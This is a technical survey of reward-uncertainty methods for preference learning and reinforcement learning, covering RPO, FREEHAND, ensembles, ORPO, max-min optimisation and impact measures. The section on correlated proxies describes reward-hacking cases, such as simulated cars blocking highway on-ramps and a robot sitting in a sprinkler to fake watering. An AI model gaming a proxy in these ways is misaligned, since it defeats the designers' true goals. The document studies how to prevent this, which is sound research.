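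Theorists often assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, which stops the constants from falling without limit, but the constants can still affect the choice. If the hypothesis set contains every shifted copy of a reward model that stays within the limits, the worst copy is the one that gives the worst answer a reward of 0. Maximin then measures rewards under each model relative to that model's worst answer. With the four options, maximin still picks B. But adding a fifth answer that nobody would choose, worth 20 under $u_1$ and −98 under $u_2$, changes the result. The lowest scores become 0 for N, 12 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so maximin picks A, which is worse than N under $u_2$.

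Gains over a fixed baseline avoid this problem because the data can determine them. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a result of this kind for rewards inferred from behaviour over time. They assume that an agent is more likely to take actions with higher long-run value. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but they all give the same difference in value between any two policies. An analyst can therefore calculate a policy's gain over a baseline without knowing which reward function is correct.

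### A reference vector

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that rewards are weighted sums of known features, as they were for Alice's robot. Their method finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that best fit the comparisons, and then builds a set $\Theta$ of weights that are close enough to $\hat\theta$ to be plausible. If $\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of policy $\pi$'s answers, the method chooses the policy that maximises

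$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \theta^\top\bigl(\phi(\pi) - v\bigr).$$

The *reference vector* $v$ acts as the baseline. The minimum has an explicit form:

$$\hat\theta^\top\bigl(\phi(\pi) - v\bigr) \;-\; f\,\bigl\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\bigl(\phi(\pi) - v\bigr)\bigr\|.$$

The first term is the estimated gain over $v$. The second is a penalty, where $f$ is the size of the set and $\Sigma$ records how the features of the compared answers differed. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the formula defined when some features never differed. A policy gets a large penalty if its features differ from $v$ in ways that the comparisons rarely tested.

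With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the norm in the penalty, evaluated at the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only the differences between $v$ and the best policy. Planning with $\hat\theta$ alone has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which its expected shortfall stays at or above 0.1 regardless of the amount of data, while the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks towards zero as data are added.

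Zhu and colleagues illustrate the choice of $v$ with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals something only about the second feature, because the first is the same for both. The norm for the first answer grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks if $v$ is zero, but is at most 1 if $v$ is the second answer's feature vector. They suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

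They also remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy. That is true for any single $\theta$, but the penalty depends on $v$, so changing $v$ can change the worst-case choice. Suppose $f$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the estimated weight on the second feature is 0.5. With $v$ at zero, the penalties are 10.05 and 10, so the first answer scores higher by 0.45. With $v$ at the second answer's features, the penalties are about 1 and 0, so the second answer has the higher score.

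The first choice of $v$ uses the zero vector as the baseline, which no answer matches. Under this choice, the large penalties for the untested feature nearly cancel, leaving almost no caution about the tested feature. The second choice is anchored maximin with an available answer as the baseline.

### A reference distribution

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to general classes of reward function, including neural networks. In their setting, people compare whole *trajectories*, or sequences of states and actions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose fit to the comparisons is within a set margin of the best fit. From this set $\mathcal{R}$, it finds the policy that maximises

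$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a known *reference distribution* of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues include the second term because the comparisons constrain the difference between two trajectories' rewards but not the reward of either one. (Earlier work on learning from recorded rewards subtracted a reference policy's value for a different reason, to make the result robust.)

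Each comparison in the data pairs a trajectory from one distribution, $\mu_0$, with a trajectory from another, $\mu_1$. Zhan and colleagues recommend using $\mu_1$ as the reference, whose average reward the algorithm can estimate from the recorded trajectories. If the true reward function is in the class and the agent can reproduce the reference distribution, then with high probability the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. This is the same guarantee as in anchored maximin, and it holds even with few comparisons. With few comparisons, however, the hypothesis set is large, and the agent may just copy the reference.

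Doing well against a better policy requires coverage of that policy. Let $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')$ be the error that reward function $r$ makes about the difference in reward between two trajectories. The *coverage coefficient* for a target policy is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{target},\, \tau' \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\bigr]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\bigr]}}\right\}.$$

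The chosen policy falls short of the target policy by an amount proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The coefficient $C$ is large if some reward function is nearly right about the recorded comparisons but overstates the reference policy's value relative to the target's. $C$ is zero when the target is the reference policy itself.

Coverage is harder to achieve for trajectories than for single steps. Suppose the right action at each of ten steps is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data. A complete trajectory can then be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely under the target policy as in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of individual steps is not enough in general, even when the total reward is a sum of rewards for each step.

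If the agent also has to learn how its actions affect the world, the guarantee relative to the reference weakens. FREEHAND then also takes the worst case over models of the world, but it uses those models only to predict the new policy's results and takes the reference's results from the data. Copying the reference can therefore have a negative lowest score, and the bound includes an extra term for errors in predicting the world. The planning step is also computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest a more practical version that replaces the strict limit on fit with a penalty.

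### A baseline policy to imitate

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, used such a penalty to turn the worst-case problem into a simple training loss. Their method, *Regularized Preference Optimization* (RPO), uses two fixed policies. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the language model before preference training, and the baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the one whose reward the method subtracts. The objective is

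$$\max_\pi \min_r \Bigl\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\bigl[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + L(r)\Bigr\}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model moves from the starting model, and the expectation also averages over prompts. The loss $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons. A reward model that fits badly remains in the hypothesis set, but its high loss makes it less likely to attain the minimum. The constants $\eta$ and $\beta$ weight the terms.

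The derivation begins by exchanging the maximum and the minimum, which is possible under certain conditions on the class of reward models. For a fixed $r$, the best policy then has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}.$$

Here $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy's reward, less the KL penalty, averages $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, so the problem becomes

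$$\min_r \Bigl\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\bigl[\beta \log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\bigr] + L(r)\Bigr\}.$$

Rearranging the formula for $\pi_r$ gives

$$r(x,y') = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_r(x).$$

Substituting this into the minimisation cancels $\log Z_r(x)$. It also cancels inside $L$, which depends only on differences between rewards. Dropping a term that does not depend on $r$ leaves

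$$\min_{\pi}\Bigl\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\bigl[-\log \pi(y' \mid x)\bigr] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is an ordinary imitation loss, which rewards the model for giving high probability to the baseline's answers, so the choice of baseline determines which answers the model learns to imitate. The second term is the loss used in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

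If the objective did not subtract the baseline's reward, $\beta \log Z_r(x)$ would remain in the minimisation. Lowering every reward for a prompt by the same constant would then reduce this term by that constant without affecting the fit to the human comparisons, so the objective could decrease without limit unless the rewards were bounded.

### Three possible answers

Liu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1 for $y_1$, 0.5 for $y_2$ and 0 for $y_3$. The data contain a single comparison, in which a person preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. The starting model gives both of these answers a probability of 0.45, so the DPO loss is

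$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This is smallest when $\pi(y_2)$ is zero, whatever positive probability $y_1$ has. DPO can therefore move any amount of probability to $y_3$, which nobody compared with anything. The paper's version of RPO uses $y_1$, the preferred answer, as the baseline. Other baselines give different results, shown here with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.005$.

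| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| DPO, one of its solutions | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RPO, baseline $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RPO, baseline starting model | 0.898 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.899 |
| RPO, baseline $y_3$ | near 0 | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 |

The DPO solution is worse than the starting model, even though it fits the comparison perfectly. RPO does even worse when $y_3$ is the baseline. No comparison involves $y_3$, so reward models that fit the data can put it far above or far below $y_1$. Switching from either answer to the other therefore risks a large loss, so a model with $y_3$ as its baseline stays with $y_3$, the worst answer.

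RPO's theory excludes this case by requiring the data to cover both the baseline and the policy RPO is compared with. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline. They prove that RPO's shortfall from any policy the data cover, measured relative to this baseline, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Unlike FREEHAND's guarantee, this bound allows RPO to do somewhat worse than the baseline, because RPO has no strict limit on fit and also penalises distance from the starting model.

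The bound is also very loose. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the shortfall from the baseline can never exceed 5, but the bound stays above 5 until there are at least seven million comparisons. The bounds for the other two methods also grow exponentially with the range of rewards. When one answer is far better than another, people nearly always pick it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

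### Results with language models

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of language models with about 7 billion parameters each, using the preferred answers as the baseline. The beta series learned from comparisons on about 60,000 prompts, and the gemma series from a smaller dataset. GPT-4 judged the models' answers.

| Measure | Series | Starting model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, from 1 to 10 | beta | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
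| | gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 adjusted for length | beta | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| | gemma | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Wins against the starting model | beta | – | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| | gemma | – | 67.3% | 71.7% |

In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time in the beta series and 54% in the gemma series. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the sampling error is about four percentage points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. RPO scored higher on every measure, but some differences are tiny.

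DPO and RPO differed more clearly during training. DPO tends to lower the probability of the answers people preferred while lowering that of the rejected answers more. With RPO, the preferred answers kept a notably higher probability. An imitation loss on those answers should have this effect whether or not the worst-case argument is the right explanation for it. The experiments used only one baseline, so they don't show how much the choice of baseline matters in practice.

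### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can approximate the hypothesis set with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately on comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes scoring each answer by the lowest reward that any member gives it. The paper argues that this prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. But overestimation is defined only once the member and the true reward share a zero point, and training on comparisons doesn't set one.

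*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if the members have different constants for a prompt, their minimum and median are "meaningless". Its remedy is to add a small penalty to the training loss of each reward model:

$$\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\bigr)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Moving both rewards by the same amount doesn't affect the fit, so a flexible enough model can reduce the penalty to zero. If the data contain one pair of answers for a prompt, the two rewards then sum to zero. The baseline is in effect a coin toss between them.

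This makes the choice depend on which answers people compared. If they compared B and N in the four-option example, the lowest centred scores are −2 for N, −3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so B is chosen. If they compared B and C, the lowest centred scores are −5 for N, −3.5 for A, −1 for B and −0.5 for C, so C is chosen. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the training data, so the models may not stay centred on new ones.

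Taking a separate minimum for each answer also weakens the usual guarantee. Suppose the baseline is a coin toss between B and N. Its expected gain over itself is zero under both reward models, but B's lowest score is 1 and N's is −2, so the ensemble method scores the baseline at −0.5. The method can therefore prefer a policy that is up to half a point worse than the baseline under one of the models. The robot's per-step minimum in Lavaland weakened the guarantee in the same way.

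Centring matters less when a method averages the ensemble. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) normalises each member's rewards and then takes the mean, mainly to make small differences between rewards easier to learn from. Among trajectories of the same length, only the rescaling can affect which one has the highest average.

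Some worst-case methods have no explicit reference. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) maximise a policy's lowest value over a set of plausible reward functions and models of the world. In practice, they approximate this by using the ensemble's average reward minus a penalty for the largest disagreement between members. The penalty also depends on the constants. With a penalty weight of 1, this approximation selects B in the four-option example, but A after we add 40 to $u_2$.

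Their rule for choosing which trajectories to ask people about avoids this problem because it uses predicted choices instead of raw rewards. It performed well in experiments. In a simulation of treating sepsis, it reached a target level of performance with about 225 comparisons, compared with about 642 for an earlier method. Networks trained the same way may end up with similar constants, which would make the missing reference less of a problem, but the objective does not ensure this.

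### Recent work on centring

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres the rewards in an ensemble of models trained with DPO. Each model $\pi_\ell$ has an implied reward of $\beta \log\bigl(\pi_\ell(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$. Before taking the minimum across models, the method subtracts each model's average implied reward for recorded answers to the same prompt. The baseline is therefore a typical recorded answer, and the developer can estimate its value without knowing the probabilities of the answers.

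Without this step, the implied rewards would still have a zero point, but a less suitable one, because it would not correspond to any default behaviour. DPO's formula leaves out $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, so it already subtracts a version of the log normalising constant that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried.

The open constant may also cause problems when there is only one reward function. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes overoptimisation and the falling probability of preferred answers to a lack of reward normalisation. It finds these problems whether or not a method compares the trained model with a starting model. N-DPO and N-SimPO, its modified versions of two methods, achieve better trade-offs between the quality of the generated text and benchmark scores, and sometimes improve both. They require one extra setting, though N-DPO's results are not very sensitive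 to it.

The same paper finds that the fall in probability is concentrated in a small number of *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. This helps explain how a model's answers can improve while the probability of the preferred answers falls.

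## Guaranteed improvement when the proxy is only correlated with the true reward

A designer may have only one proxy reward, which she believes roughly tracks what she wants, rather than a list of rival reward functions. For example, average speed seems a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. But when researchers trained a few autonomous cars in a simulator to raise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway moved faster, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

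*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define this kind of failure, which it calls *reward hacking*. In the traffic example, the reference policy is a model of ordinary human driving. It allows the definition to exclude proxies that were never any good, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. It also provides a threshold, which is needed because a policy can be mediocre without having exploited the proxy.

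Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. This is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and the policy's value $J(\pi,R)$ is its average reward under it. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if $r$ is positive and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r,$$

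where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$. Adding a constant to the true reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither the correlation nor the comparison with the reference policy.

The definition requires much less of the proxy than the earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, which applies only if the proxy equals the true reward up to scaling. An $r$-correlated proxy can differ from the true reward by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely or never reaches.

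### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO), which maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows quickly if the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely does. The penalty is larger when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is weaker.

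Language-model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action instead. This penalty can stay small while small differences between the policies add up over time. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The KL divergence also grows more slowly than the chi-squared divergence. For behaviour that is 100 times as common under the new policy, the KL penalty depends on log 100, about 4.6, while the chi-squared penalty depends on 100.

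Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments: traffic control, glucose control, a pandemic simulator, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In the tomato grid, the robot earns a bonus for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

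| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every policy did worse than the reference policy when there was no penalty, and better with the chi-squared penalty. However, the penalized results use the best penalty weight, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward, and a designer normally can't do that.

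### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO relies on one proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead use a set of value hypotheses. The set contains every reward function $R$ that, under the reference policy, has mean $M$, standard deviation $V$ and correlation $r$ with the proxy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set.

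The method is anchored maximin, although its formula looks like raw maximin because it subtracts nothing. Every candidate assigns the reference policy the same value, $M$, so each policy's lowest value is $M$ plus its lowest gain over the reference policy.

To see the effect of the shared mean and standard deviation, suppose the reference policy divides its time equally between three kinds of behaviour.

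| Behaviour | Share of time | Proxy | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| H | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three reward functions have mean 0 and variance 2/3, and both $R_1$ and $R_2$ have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. No other reward function has that mean, variance and correlation, so these two make up the whole hypothesis set. If the agent can divide its time freely, it replaces H with F, which gains 1/3 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$.

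Adding 10 to $R_1$ leaves its correlation with the proxy at 0.5, so the correlation condition can't rule out the new version. But $R_1$ is now always higher than $R_2$, so maximin depends only on $R_2$ and the agent spends all its time on G. Under $R_1$, this is worse than the reference policy by 1. Adding 10 to both candidates would not have changed the agent's choice.

Subtracting a baseline does not fix the scale of the candidate rewards, but giving them a common standard deviation does. Multiplying $R_1$ alone by 10 makes the agent divide its time almost equally between F and G instead of two to one, while multiplying both candidates by 10 leaves its plan unchanged. Liu and colleagues can therefore set $M$ to 0 and $V$ to 1 without affecting the policy, but they could not let each candidate have its own mean and standard deviation.

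If the agent can't avoid H and can only replace G with F, doing so raises the proxy by 1/3. It raises the true reward by 2/3 if $R_1$ is correct but lowers it by 1/3 if $R_2$ is correct, which would be reward hacking. The max-min agent therefore stays with the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction that includes this case to prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but their lower bound on the improvement in true reward can't exceed zero.

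### The bound, term by term

Let $P$ be the proxy after we subtract its mean under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation. With $M = 0$ and $V = 1$, every candidate has the form

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Q,$$

where $Q$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with $P$. If $Q$ meets these conditions, so does $-Q$. The set therefore contains opposite opinions about everything the proxy fails to capture, which on its own would keep the agent at the baseline. Only the shared part, $rP$, gives it a reason to leave.

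Let $g$ be the policy's gain in $P$ over the reference policy. If the true reward is in the set, Liu and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R) \;\ge\; r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The term $rg$ is the true gain that the correlation predicts. With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of one standard deviation gives an expected true gain of 0.6 standard deviations. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.8 in this example, measures how much of the true reward's variation the proxy leaves unexplained. The last factor comes from assuming the most harmful possible $Q$, and measures how far the policy departs from the reference policy in ways that the proxy gain does not account for. The expression under its root can't be negative, because raising the proxy by $g$ requires a divergence of at least $g^2$.

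Suppose $r = 0.6$ and $g = 1$. If the divergence is 2, the bound is

$$0.6 - 0.8\sqrt{2-1} = -0.2,$$

so the policy could be worse than the reference policy. If the divergence is 1.25, the bound is

$$0.6 - 0.8\sqrt{1.25-1} = 0.2,$$

so the policy is better by at least 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward. The proxy gain is the same in both cases, but the second policy achieves it with less unrelated change.

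Following the rejected policy less often doesn't help. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between that policy and the reference policy has half the proxy gain and a quarter of the divergence, so its bound is −0.1.

ORPO's penalty comes from a similar bound, which in the same units is

$$\frac{1}{r}\Bigl(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

For the two policies above, ORPO's bound is about −0.22 and 0.18. Liu and colleagues' bound is tighter because it is the exact worst case. But when the proxy gain is positive, both bounds are above zero exactly when $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$, which in the example means a divergence below about 1.56. The max-min method can choose differently among the policies that pass, but it can't guarantee an improvement for any policy that ORPO's bound rejects.

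Both bounds depend on knowing the correlation. If the designer assumes 0.6 and the true correlation is 0.3, the policy calculated to guarantee a gain of 0.2 could lose about 0.18. Assuming too low a correlation is safer, because the bound still holds if the true correlation is higher.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

How often the reference policy does something also limits how low a candidate reward can rate it. If the reward has standard deviation 1, a behaviour that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time can score at most about 10 below the mean. For a behaviour that takes up 0.01% of the time, the limit is about 100. A behaviour that never occurs has no limit, because its reward doesn't affect the mean, the standard deviation or the correlation.

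The theorem therefore excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does. Even a perfect correlation would not help with such behaviour, just as Alice's proxy contained no information about lava.

In practice, researchers estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancies with a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell their behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code was barely learning. In the traffic simulation, its loss stayed near 1.4, the level expected from guessing. With much more training, they reduced the loss to below 0.2. This made unfamiliar behaviour less common, but raised the total training time from about 5 hours to 10 for traffic, and from 7 to 37 for glucose.

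### How the max-min method performed

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments and ORPO's original discriminator training. In the table below, scores are in standard deviations, and the reference policy scores 0 in every column. The worst case excludes behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

| Environment | Assumed correlation | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
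|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies had better worst cases than ORPO everywhere and beat the reference policy on true reward in all five environments. ORPO earned more true reward in three of them, but in the pandemic simulation it fell below the reference policy, so by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it was reward hacking. (It had beaten the reference policy in their own runs.)

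However, none of the max-min policies was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. Their worst-case scores were all below zero, while the reference policy would have scored zero. An exact solution would have scored at least zero, so the training did not find one. Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees only a policy that small adjustments would barely improve, which need not be the best policy available.

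The choice of correlation is another weakness. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case, which doesn't show that the true reward has that correlation. The traffic policy's worst case is −268 at the assumed correlation of 0.3, −2,795 at 0.1, and still negative, at −22, when the correlation is 0.9.

Unseen behaviour also complicates the comparison. On the tomato grid, ORPO with the better-trained discriminator had a worst case of −1.09, better than the max-min policy's −1.37. The max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time on unseen behaviour, compared with 0.003% for ORPO. The unseen behaviour would have to be worth less than about −13,500 for that difference to put the max-min policy ahead. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator found no unseen behaviour under any policy, but it may have missed some.

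A narrower hypothesis set gave better results. In a variant called Linear Max-Min, every candidate is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, so the designer has to know which features matter and whether each is good or bad. Over candidates built from the proxy's own features, the worst case was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, so these policies improved on the reference policy under every candidate. But the true rewards also depended on commute time and political cost, which the proxies left out. Over candidates built from the true rewards' features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

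### When the facts are uncertain instead

Researchers had already used relative guarantees for agents that know the reward but not the consequences of their actions. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) considers an agent with an inaccurate model of the world and known limits on the model's errors. Minimising *robust baseline regret* is anchored maximin applied to possible models of the world instead of value hypotheses.

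Comparing the new policy with the baseline under the same model cancels any uncertainty that affects them equally. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route has a first stretch that takes between 5 and 15 minutes and a second that takes 10. A new route shares the first stretch, but its second takes 8 minutes, so it is 2 minutes faster under every model. Someone who compared the new route's worst time, 23 minutes, with the old route's average of 20 would reject the new route.

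The agent can improve on the baseline in states where its model is accurate and follow the baseline elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Their approximate algorithm still significantly outperformed standard approaches in several domains.

The agent could have used raw maximin, because all its models share one reward function and a delivery time of 23 minutes means the same under each of them. It subtracts the baseline to guarantee no loss relative to that baseline. An agent that is uncertain about values also needs the subtraction because, without it, comparing rewards across its candidate reward functions is meaningless.

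*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) applies *relative pessimism* to an agent that learns only from recorded behaviour. In its game, the agent picks a policy and a *critic* responds with an estimate of each action's long-run value. The critic tries to make the policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded actions, but is penalised if its estimates don't fit the recorded rewards and transitions. The parameter $\beta$ controls the size of this penalty.

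If the agent copies the recorded behaviour, its gain is zero whatever the critic estimates. With enough data, a policy that scores at least zero in this game is also no worse than the recorded behaviour in reality, provided the critic can choose the correct value estimates. The correct estimates incur no penalty, so the critic would pick others only if they made the policy look at least as bad. This argument works for any non-negative $\beta$, so a poorly chosen setting may reduce the improvement but does not remove the guarantee. By contrast, the bound for correlated proxies can fail if the designer sets $r$ too high.

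## How anchored worst-case choice differs from penalising impact

The worst-case methods described so far treat every function in the set as possibly correct. An *impact measure* also compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline under many goals, but none of those goals has to be correct. The agent pursues its task reward minus a penalty for changing what it could still achieve. If it leaves most goals as achievable as before, it may leave the right one achievable too, even though nobody has written it down.

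Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, contrast penalising impact with maximising the worst case over a set of reward functions. The worst-case approach requires someone to specify the set, and they don't assume that a designer can.

### Two penalties

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most value the agent could get from auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. The agent's reward is

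$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Constants added to the auxiliary goals cancel, as they do in anchored maximin.

Constants added to the values can matter again if the designer rescales the penalty. *Conservative Agency* divides the total change by a scale factor, which in its experiments was the total value of doing nothing, $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. With one auxiliary goal, a fall in value from 10 to 8 gives a penalty of 2/10. Adding 90 to both values reduces the penalty to 2/100. The paper also suggests dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids the problem because the constants cancel in that penalty too.

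*Relative reachability* penalises the agent for losing access to states of the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(\rho(s';x) - \rho(s;x),\, 0\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline state and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. In the simplest version, $\rho(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. Another version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

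Some earlier methods penalised the agent for being unable to return to its starting state. Any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability gives it only a weak reason. In a room with 100 vases where nothing else can change, breaking one vase puts half of the room's possible states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking them all leaves a single reachable state, for a penalty of almost 1. The first vase therefore adds about as much to the penalty as the other 99 together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, which would bring people's values back into the measure.

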